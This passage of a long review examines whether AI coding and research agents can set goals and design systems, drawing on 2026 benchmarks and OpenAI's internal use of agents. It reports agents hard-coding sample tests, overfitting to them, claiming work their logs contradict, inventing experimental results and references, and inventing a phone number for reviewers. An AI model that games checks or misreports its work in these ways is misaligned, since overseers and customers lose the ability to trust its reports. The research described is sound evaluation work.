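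Claude Opus 4.8 passed 38.2% of the test cases in *ICAE-Bench* and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%. No model passed every case on more than 13 of the 480 projects. Missing information explains only part of these low scores. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74% of the hidden requirements, more than Opus 4.8 did, but scored slightly lower. On a subset of 50 projects, *ICAE-Bench* gave the agents all the answers at the start, and four of the six models still did worse than with the original document. Those agents had the facts, but in fragments that they had to assemble into a consistent plan. Assembling them is part of design, although a long list of fragments also makes it easier to forget one while coding.

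AgentSWE has 25 tasks. In ten, the builder (the coding agent under test) starts with an empty folder and has to create an agent that, for example, translates scientific PDFs or repairs bugs. In another ten, it adds capabilities to an existing product, such as the coding tool Aider. In the other five, it tries to raise a working agent's score on a public benchmark. In the creation and editing tasks, the builder gets feedback on two sample cases. Wang and colleagues then run the finished agent on six new cases, which cover parts of the requirement that the samples leave out, and a model grades the results from 0 to 100.

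The highest average score was 19.1 for creation and 31.6 for editing. In the optimization tasks, no builder closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect score on average. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two DeepSeek models and a small Qwen model in this comparison, so the scores don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. The scores are also noisy, as GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts at the same editing task.

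### Failures of design, execution and honesty in AgentSWE

Builders often fitted their agents to the sample cases. The agents from eleven creation runs each scored at least 90 on the samples but averaged 9.9 on the new cases. In one optimization task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro built an agent that used keywords in each request to pick ready-made instructions for the types of request in the samples. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the samples but fell by 15.1 on new cases.

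Sorting requests by keyword was a bad design decision because the agent was bound to do poorly on requests outside its list of keywords. A missing goal doesn't explain the failure, since the requirement covered what the new cases tested. Another builder wrote its two sample cases directly into the code. This is harder to excuse as a misjudgement, and resembles the shop's agent storing 2,000 searches with their answers. Some of the overfitting was also unfinished execution. In eight of ten editing runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the builder never fixed a violated requirement that the feedback had named.

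Other builders delivered what Wang and colleagues call hollow runtimes, code that looks complete but does little or nothing when it runs. Of 270 attempts by newly created agents at the held-out cases, 157 failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. A model that reviewed the source code rated agents that scored zero almost as highly as the rest, with averages of 44.2 and 45.8 when the weak Qwen builder is excluded.

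Crashes are failures of execution and testing, but failures that don't crash the program are harder to classify. In 28 of the 33 editing runs that delivered anything, at least one new capability was missing, incomplete or never called by the rest of the program. An agent that writes a component but doesn't connect it may have the coordination problem that Simon expected of piecemeal design, or it may have had a sound plan and skipped a step.

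Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment that bears on this. On two creation tasks, they gave a builder either no advice, a prescribed design with the components and their connections, or an instruction to write extra cases and run its agent on them. Each score is the average of three builds:

| Task | No advice | Prescribed design | Instruction to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific PDFs | 39.2 | 40.4 | 48.9 |
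| Turning documents into slides | 29.6 | 7.4 | 31.2 |

Supplying a design made no difference to the first task and seems to have harmed the second, which suggests that lack of a good design was not the main obstacle. The evidence is weak, because the experiment used one fairly small model and the prescribed design may have suited the slide task badly. The gain from testing was within the normal variation between builds.

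In nine of 61 final reports on creation and optimization, builders also claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this. In 13 of the 33 editing runs, the finished agents, when used, reported outcomes that their logs contradicted. The models may have been dishonest, or they may have failed to check their claims. Unlike the transcripts in InnovationEval, AgentSWE's records don't prove that the builder had noticed the contradiction. Either way, a customer who can't read code has little protection against such a report.

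### The C compiler

The C compiler that Carlini's Claude agents wrote in early 2026 is stronger evidence that agents can structure a large system. Carlini asked for an optimizing compiler, written from scratch, that could replace GCC (a standard open-source compiler), build the Linux kernel and support several types of processor. Carlini specified one important part of the structure, an internal representation in which each variable receives a value only once, which makes programs easier to optimize. The agents had to work out how to build that representation and design the rest of the architecture. No agent was in charge, and each chose its own next task.

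Carlini's main contribution was the checks on the agents' work. Carlini wrote that "most of my effort went into designing the environment around Claude", which meant finding good test suites, writing programs that checked results, and adding tests after watching the agents make mistakes. When the agents began to break old features while adding new ones, Carlini set up stricter automatic testing of every change.

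Carlini himself also worked out how to divide the hardest part of the job, compiling Linux. All 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. He had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handle the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had handled. The agents could then look for different bugs at the same time. Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the project's design.

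The agents had good existing compilers to follow. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, found that the first major version already contained the basic architecture, which resembled GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework Lattner created. Lattner called the result a "competent textbook implementation" with nothing novel. Choosing a known architecture is still method design, as it was for the human experts in TasteVal, and the agents kept its parts working together over 100,000 lines. But the compiler is little evidence that they could find a good structure for a system without such precedents.

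It also shows the limits of the agents' control over the structure. Near the end, new features and repairs frequently broke existing ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults but did not fully succeed. The compiler's output for one piece of Linux's start-up code was over 60 kilobytes, above the 32-kilobyte limit, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimization turned off, although one agent had the job of improving this.

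Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* for trials like Carlini's, in which researchers set an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, study its work in detail and sometimes help it. In another such trial, hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents at the software company Cursor spent a week writing a web browser. They produced over a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for general use. In Kapoor and Kirgis's own trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it through Apple's review. The agent lost track of the right login details and invented a phone number for the reviewers, and a person had to step in once.

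Such trials can reveal an ability that a benchmark misses because an agent failed for an incidental reason. They don't give a success rate, and the person who helps may be supplying some of the design.

### Software without a standard design

Software that itself uses language models has far fewer textbook designs. In *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, Goedecke (2026) argues that agents often choose the wrong kind of system when designing such software. The argument is based on a software engineer's observations of a handful of cases.

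In the main case, a user wanted a tool that would detect when one stored memory contradicted another. A language model can do this by reading both. The agent instead spent weeks on a system that translated the memories into logical formulas and compared those, and the system never worked. When the user asked why, Claude explained that this was a known problem, unsolved for 130 years. Goedecke had similar trouble with a flashcard program, where agents tried to sort cards by searching for keywords when they could have used a language model.

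Goedecke considers three explanations. The first is that most of the code models learn from is older than language models. The second is that their later training probably gives them few chances to write programs that call other models. Goedecke prefers the third, that agents are weak at software design in general. For example, they also build complicated schemes to keep data synchronised where slightly outdated data would do.

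These cases can't show how common the problem is, because nobody counted how often agents chose well in such projects. The user had also asked for the "state of the art" approach, which may have encouraged something elaborate. But AgentSWE's keyword-sorting agent, which also had a language model available, is a similar case from a controlled test. The agent in the memory project failed at design even by a narrow definition, because it could write a sophisticated program and explain why the method was hopeless, yet it didn't use that knowledge when choosing the method.

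### Passing tests and good design

Tests check what a program does with certain inputs, but much of the value of a good design appears later, when someone has to change the program. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Tessl, argues that hidden tests can't detect whether an agent chose sensible abstractions or whether its code fits the rest of the system. It also notes that such tests may reject a good alternative solution, as Ambig-SWE's tests could. A test score can therefore make a design look better or worse than it is.

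An experiment in *ICAE-Bench* suggests that an agent can pass more tests while designing worse software. The researchers put example cases into GLM-5.1's workspace as files, although the agent could already get the same examples by asking. Its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, while a reviewing model's score for its designs fell from 43.2 to 38.5. The agent could run its program against the files, and it may have worked to match them at the expense of structure. The design score is a weak measure, though, because the reviewing model in AgentSWE could learn little from reading code.

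Human reviewers found a similar gap in 2025. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and it passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. The four would each have needed about 26 more minutes of work. Most of their faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy formatting, which have little to do with design.

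METR (2026) followed this with a larger study. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 submissions from five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the submissions that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had originally merged. Some of the rejected submissions had poor code quality, but others didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The agents had no chance to respond to criticism, which a human contributor would normally have.

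A more direct test of a design is to have someone extend the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build a program from scratch and then add to it in stages. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses its internal structure. One of the 36 problems is a tool for searching source code, which handles only Python at first, then JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python throughout the program will have to rewrite much of it. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages, and no model got through a whole problem without a failure.

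Orlanski and colleagues also measure how far a program's complexity collects in a few large functions, which they call structural erosion. They give each function *f* a weight:

weight(*f*) = *C* × √*L*

*C* is roughly the number of decision points in the function plus one, and *L* is its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with *C* above 10. Suppose a program has ten functions, each with *C* = 4 and 16 lines. Each weighs 4 × √16 = 16, and erosion is zero. An agent then adds several features to one function, which grows to *C* = 20 and 100 lines. That function now weighs 20 × √100 = 200 and the other nine weigh 144 together, so erosion is 200/344, or 58%. If the agent had put the features into new small functions, erosion would have stayed at zero.

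Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' attempts, and their code was on average twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-written projects. Telling agents to write clean code improved their initial code but didn't slow its decline.

Whether such code causes trouble later is less clear. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, took benchmark tasks, deleted the bodies of relevant functions and had agents rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the same tests as the human originals. The same model then attempted the benchmark task on both versions, and did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the difference, and small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors explained more. A program can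 therefore have a high erosion score without being harder for agents to extend.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached a conclusion more favourable to agents. They reconstructed 100 sequences of three real changes and had agents attempt each later change twice, once on top of the developers' code and once on top of their own. The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on their own code, but two thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed a test from an earlier change. Where the agents' code still passed every earlier test and hadn't already solved the next task, they solved 2.7 percentage points more tasks on it than on the developers' code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). The agents' lower success rate on their own code therefore came mainly from mistakes they had left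 in it, which suggests a problem of execution more than of structure.

The studies' findings differ on code that passes its tests, and the size of the changes may be one reason. The typical change in Pan and colleagues' sequences was 17 lines in a single file. Patel and colleagues found an average drop of 4 points for bug fixes but 8 points for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where poor structure should matter more. They also tested older models. In both studies an agent made the later changes, and a person might find the same code harder or easier to work with.

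### Whether there is a time trend

FeatureBench, ICAE-Bench and AgentSWE each compare models from roughly one period, so none of them yet shows how fast agents are improving. Carlini tried the compiler project with every Claude 4 model, which gives an informal trend. The earliest could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. This is fast progress on a whole system, but we can't tell how much came from better structure and how much from better coding.

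METR's study of maintainers covers models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The share of submissions that maintainers would merge rose more slowly than the share that passed the tests, by 9.6 percentage points per year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points per year (standard error 12.1). METR treats these results as weak evidence that progress is slower by the maintainers' standard.

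Orlanski and colleagues tested successive models from two companies, which makes SlopCodeBench the nearest thing to a time trend for software structure:

| Model | Stages with every test passed | Stages with all core tests passed | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | 0.73 |
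| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 |

Both series improved by 8 to 11 points on the core tests, which cover only the behaviour the instructions state or show. On the stricter measure, which also includes unstated edge cases and everything from earlier stages, OpenAI's models gained 5 points and Anthropic's lost one. Erosion fell by a third in OpenAI's series and rose slightly in Anthropic's. With 196 stages, one point is only about two stages, so the small changes mean little. The opposite trends in erosion suggest that better coding doesn't automatically improve structure, and that structure can improve quickly in some models.

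Orlanski and colleagues ran each model in its own company's scaffold, which may account for some of the differences. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gorinova and colleagues list scores for Claude Opus 4.6 that range from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the scaffold.

ICAE-Bench could provide a better trend because it includes both a short request and a full requirements document for the same projects. Researchers could run several generations of models on both versions, using one scaffold, to see whether the performance gap between the versions is closing.

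## Can models choose worthwhile questions and set their own standard of success?

Software builders usually start from someone else's need, whereas researchers often have to decide what is worth finding out and what result would count as an answer. Research therefore tests goal setting more directly than software benchmarks do. In the clearest such test, from November 2026, the newest models designed studies that were better on paper than those a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly chose less valuable questions. Like most results on goal setting, this one depends on people's opinions of what is good, and those people didn't always agree.

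### Questions and designs in political science

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes a test called SnyderBench. In it, 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, each wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each proposal had to combine an important question with a study that could answer it. As examples of good taste, Hall and Myers gave the models summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a prominent political economist who was Hall's doctoral advisor and frequent co-author.

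Graders then compared pairs of proposals, one from a model and one condensed from a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models and others were doctoral candidates in American politics who knew little of Snyder's work. For each pair, they judged which design would more convincingly answer its own research question, and which proposal would teach us more about something important in American politics, supposing nobody knew the answers yet. Unlike TasteVal, SnyderBench therefore scores goal setting as well as method design, and it scores them separately.

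On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder in only 9% of comparisons. Nearly every model released before 2026 did worse than the papers, while nearly every frontier model the two companies have released since then did better. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't. This can mislead, because a state that makes it easier to vote by mail may already have more politically engaged residents, which could explain its higher turnout. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule treats similar people or places differently. For example, if a law applies only to towns with more than 5,000 inhabitants, a researcher can compare towns just above and just below that size.

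The comparison probably favours the models. Snyder published many of the papers decades ago, and the models could learn from what researchers have since discovered about studying cause and effect. Snyder also had to find real data and carry out each study, whereas a model can propose an elegant natural experiment without anyone checking whether the records exist or whether officials applied the law as written.

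The graders rated even the recent models' proposals substantially lower than Snyder's on the value of the question. Part of this gap could come from a trade-off between the value and design scores, because good natural experiments exist for some questions and not for others. It is much easier to find one that shows whether candidates gain votes by appearing first on the ballot than one that explains why American politics has become more polarised. A model that looks for a clean experiment first and then accepts whatever question that experiment answers will score well on design and badly on value, though it might still recognise a better question if it saw one.

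The result is also hard to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers consider whether the models scored low because they lack a sense of what makes political research important, or because the quality of a question in this field is too vague a notion for anyone to aim at. They suggest that people might even judge a research question to be good because a human came up with it. Blind grading should have removed that preference, unless the graders could recognise AI writing.

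Graders can favour Snyder's questions overall and still often disagree about individual pairs, so their disagreement doesn't mean that the models lost by bad luck. If the graders had tossed coins, the models would have won about half the comparisons. If every grader instead chose Snyder's question 65% of the time, regardless of the pair, the models would win only 35% of comparisons, but two graders would agree on 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of pairs, which is no more than chance would produce given their shared preference. This preference could reflect real quality, but it could equally reflect a familiar subject or style.

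### What happens when someone carries out the idea

A good proposal doesn't always lead to good research, as Chenglei Si and colleagues showed with earlier models. In their first study, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, but less feasible. In a second study, from 2025, experts carried out both kinds of ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by AI agents, reports that the AI ideas lost their advantage in novelty and that reviewers gave higher ratings to the finished projects based on human ideas.

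Si and colleagues found that the models' ideas often were vague about implementation, left out important comparisons or relied on unrealistic assumptions. A reader can easily see that a proposal is unusual, but may notice these faults only when trying to build it. An idea may even look novel because earlier researchers saw that it wouldn't work and never wrote it down.

These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and the review found no later results as of September 2026. They show that an advantage on paper can disappear in practice, which is a reason for caution about the designs in SnyderBench. They don't establish that this would happen with a model like Fable 5.2.

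More recent agents have also had good initial ideas and failed to develop them. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, experts found the agents' first hypotheses cogent and interesting. But when experiments refuted those hypotheses, the agents struggled to find a new approach. They also misjudged when to act on feedback and which aspects of the question would make a compelling paper. Researchers have to make such choices throughout a project, so a test that grades only the proposal doesn't measure how well agents make them.

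Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, followed agents from choosing an idea to finishing a paper. Their evaluation, ResearchArena, gave each agent a field of computer science, such as computer vision or operating system design, and short guidelines on what each stage of the research should produce. The agent chose its own question and criteria for success. It had to search the literature, propose a testable hypothesis and state in advance what would confirm or refute it, then plan and run the experiments, write the paper and revise it. Three agents each made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

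Zhang and colleagues had the papers reviewed in three ways. An automatic reviewer developed at Stanford read only the paper and scored it from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and experimental records. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper, its records and the other reviews.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
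|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and records | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradict their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers whose experiments were too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that departed from the agent's plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference. The automatic reviewer, judging by the paper alone, rated Claude Code's work about as highly as human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which averaged 5.42 after weighting for the share that the conference accepts. But its scores barely distinguish good papers from bad ones. It gave accepted papers only 0.25 points more than rejected ones, while the conference's human reviewers gave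 them 1.52 points more.

They identified experimental rigour as the main weakness. Some agents reported results that their experiments had not produced. Many papers relied on a single small dataset or model, or on one run of an experiment whose results vary by chance. In 28 of the 117 projects, the agent departed from its own plan, for example by leaving out a planned comparison. This matters because an agent that sets its own standard of success can also lower it when the work gets difficult. A customer with a fixed test would notice the lower standard, but someone who reads only the finished paper may not.

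The agents failed in different ways. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2 per project, but spent only about four hours on each and often invented the missing results. Codex planned only 5.7 experiments per project and frequently described its work as a pilot study, so its papers were mostly honest but proved little. Claude Code planned 10.6 and spent 13 hours per project. An agent with no outside standard to meet can lower its goals until the work is easy, or keep them and falsely claim to have met them.

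To test whether a lack of computing power was to blame, Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat the eight topics that needed GPUs on more powerful H100s. Its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and they concluded that the bottleneck was experiment design rather than compute. The result is convincing for Codex, since extra power can't help an agent that doesn't plan to use it, but they didn't repeat the test with the other two agents. The test also can't separate poor design from poor execution, because an agent that planned good experiments but ran them badly might not benefit from faster GPUs either.

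ResearchArena provides less evidence about whether the agents asked good questions. The agent reviewers gave every author its lowest rating for experimental rigour, and Claude Code did best on novelty and significance. The human inspectors checked whether numbers and references were genuine, but didn't judge novelty because they considered it subjective. So the study's most reliable findings are about how agents tested their ideas. Its agents are also several model generations old, and TasteVal shows how much experiment design has improved since.

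### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

Deciding how to measure success can be a task of its own, as it was for whoever chose the online shop's 80% target. METR's November update (by Kinniment and colleagues) includes such a task, in which models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. The model has to pick an ability that matters, find a way to measure it and prevent agents from getting a high score by cheating.

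Newsroom America, summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports less harsh grades from METR, which rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The grades are the better guide because they are METR's own wording for the level the models have reached. The two accounts may be compatible, since a design can just meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to build.

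The grades are among the few signs of a trend in goal setting, and they show improvement within a year. But two verbal grades aren't enough to estimate a doubling time, and we don't know how often a METR researcher's own first draft would meet the same standard.

METR (2026) found a related weakness when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release in June 2026. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, however, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. One would expect this pattern if execution were ahead of goal setting, but METR observed the weakness on a single research task.

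In METR's other judgment task, models score critiques of philosophical arguments. They did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, on which it had tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026). Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built the dataset to test reasoning about questions with no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, such as whether utilitarianism is true (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2025). They reasoned that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a particular objection to it is weak.

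The dataset contains 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Human raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several properties, including how central its target is to the text's argument, how strongly it attacks that target, and whether its claims are correct. They also give an overall score. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and five other people rated some of them.

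One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The objection in another critique is that the second premise is itself a moral claim, because it covers her moral beliefs too. The raters gave that one between 0.95 and 1.

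Cooper and colleagues measure how far a model's ratings are from a person's with a weighted sum of the differences:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × irrelevant material + 0.05 × focus on a single issue

Each term stands for the absolute difference between the two ratings on that item. (They use a simpler formula when the person found the critique unclear.) On the bad critique, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 overall, by 0.9 on centrality times strength and by 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. The average losses were much smaller:

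| Model | Version date | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.360 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.290 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.242 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.222 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.211 |

Three human raters had average losses of 0.139, 0.151 and 0.159 against Cooper's first ratings. On the critiques they rated, GPT-5's loss was between 0.204 and 0.211. If we take 0.15 as the human level, Anthropic's models closed about two thirds of the gap to it in a year and a half, which was rapid progress on a task without an automatic check. Models also got better at ranking critiques of the same argument, so their improvement did not come only from giving lower scores overall.

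If that progress had continued at the same rate, models would have reached the human level around the middle of 2026, but METR found that they still fell short in November. Progress may have slowed, or METR may have compared the models with a more demanding human standard. Cooper's own ratings were 0.123 from the raters' final average before double-checking and 0.077 after, so a model could match a person's initial ratings and still be well behind that person's revised ones.

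Extra reasoning, which helps models with mathematics and code, helped little here. Thinking before answering slightly improved Claude Opus 4.1's ranking of critiques and made Claude Sonnet 4's worse. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this thinking mainly on problems with easily checked answers, and that the benefits don't carry over. They also warn that models could score well without understanding the arguments, because the researchers' long critiques are nearly always strong and model-written critiques are disproportionately weak.

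### What counts as a correct judgment

Whether a mathematical counterexample holds doesn't depend on who checks it, but most of the judgments above have no such independent answer. Researchers have instead used what experts prefer, how far judges agree, and what happens when someone acts on the judgment.

Expert preference is the easiest to collect, but it depends on the choice of experts. Doctoral candidates may value a research question differently from Snyder's senior colleagues. Preference also limits what a test can show. In the argument-scoring task, a model loses points whenever it differs from the human rating, even when it is right, so the test can't detect judgment better than the raters' own.

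Agreement between judges shows whether they are responding to the same thing, and researchers can sometimes increase it. Cooper and colleagues had four people independently rate the same 52 critiques, and two others rate some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. The researchers asked them to change a rating only for a reason to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed. The raters' average distances from the final consensus ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Most large disagreements had arisen because raters read a text differently, and only three remained large after the discussion.

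SnyderBench's graders might also agree more if they had a detailed rubric and time to talk. An experimenter could replace the question of which research question is more important with more specific ones: whether earlier research has already answered it, who would act differently on learning the answer, and whether the result would apply beyond one state. If the graders still agreed no more often than chance, that would support the idea that question quality in this field is mostly a matter of personal taste.

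Even judges who agree closely can share the same mistakes, and AI judges may share more of them because developers train them on similar text. Si and colleagues' reviewers rated the models' ideas as more novel on paper, but that advantage disappeared after the experiments. In ResearchArena, both kinds of automatic review gave agents credit for openly reporting failed experiments, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not count as a strength.

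Judging a question by its results comes closest to an independent check. Researchers can carry out a proposed study and see whether it produces a clear answer, or wait to see whether others build on it. But results also depend on execution, so a good question may look bad if the study is done poorly. Si and colleagues dealt with this by having experts carry out both the human and the model ideas, much as TasteVal gives every designer the same Coder. That takes a lot of expert time and still measures only the quality of the finished project. Whether a question changes a field may take years to become clear, and by then the model that proposed it will be obsolete.

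Poor agreement between graders makes it especially hard to estimate how fast models improve. Suppose that graders recognise the better of two research questions 60% of the time. A model that always asked a worse question than Snyder would win 40% of comparisons, and one that always asked a better question would win 60%. Only 20 percentage points would separate the two models, and two graders would agree on just 52% of pairs. Real progress could easily look like random variation between models, so a flat trend on such a test would be weak evidence that models had stopped improving. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

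## What does real work inside AI companies show?

AI companies use agents in their own research, on tasks that nobody prepared as a test, so their records should show how well agents handle ordinary work. At OpenAI, agents' completion rate on two-to-four-hour tasks from researchers doubled between March and October 2026. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably because AI helped. Neither trend shows whether execution or design improved more, because researchers choose what to delegate and because faster execution can speed up research even if the ideas don't improve.

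### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Since a person supplies the goal and directs the work, a system can meet this definition by executing tasks, with little ability to design. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

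By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that this total doesn't necessarily represent the work of three additional researchers, because it includes time an agent spends repeating a failed experiment all night. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day by October, and also notes that running time doesn't measure the quality of the work.

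Other signs from OpenAI suggest that agents became better at building, running and repairing experiments. Several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help. Each active experimenter ran more experiments, although OpenAI had also acquired more computing power.

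OpenAI's November account also has some evidence about ideas. Researchers the company interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

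If the interviewees remembered correctly, agents contributed more to designing methods for the later model than for the earlier one. But an agent can help generate an insight by proposing it or by running the experiment that leads a person to it, and only proposing the insight would be design.

### How OpenAI estimates success

Researchers' requests usually don't come with a scoring rule, as benchmark tasks do, so OpenAI had an AI agent review past sessions. The reviewer judged whether the agent in each session had succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This is a sensible precaution, since agents sometimes imply that they succeeded when they didn't, as both models did in InnovationEval.

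It also recorded how often a person had to step in. In the six months before the September account, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so a success rate that includes those tasks measures what a person and an agent achieve together.

For its November account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI updated the method and estimated how often agents succeeded without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

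| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% figure as trouble with core software engineering.

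The contrast isn't between execution and design, because somebody has normally settled the goal in advance in both kinds of work. Serving code may involve more method design, since engineers can make a model run faster in many ways, but it also has to work with a lot of existing software, and the tasks may be longer. The two kinds of work differ by 54 percentage points, more than twice the improvement between March and October in either row of the table, so a moderate change in what researchers delegate could shift the average considerably.

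A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of tasks can affect an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of the tasks that suit it and 10% of the rest, and never improves. If 26% of the tasks that researchers delegate suit it, it succeeds at 23% overall. If the researchers learn what it is good at and raise that share to 72%, it succeeds at 46%. The success rate doubles because the researchers got better at delegating. OpenAI warned that its figures don't isolate changes in the agents' ability.

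Selection can also hide progress if people give better agents harder work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person, which corrects for longer tasks but not for vaguer requests. A researcher might have delegated a three-hour task in March with exact instructions and another in October with a single sentence.

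OpenAI's success rates count only tasks with a known outcome, which adds another kind of selection. It is much easier to check whether an agent fixed a crash than whether it picked the most informative experiment. The rates therefore probably include too few design tasks, both because researchers keep design decisions for themselves and because the classifier can't always label the outcomes.

### Anthropic's faster progress

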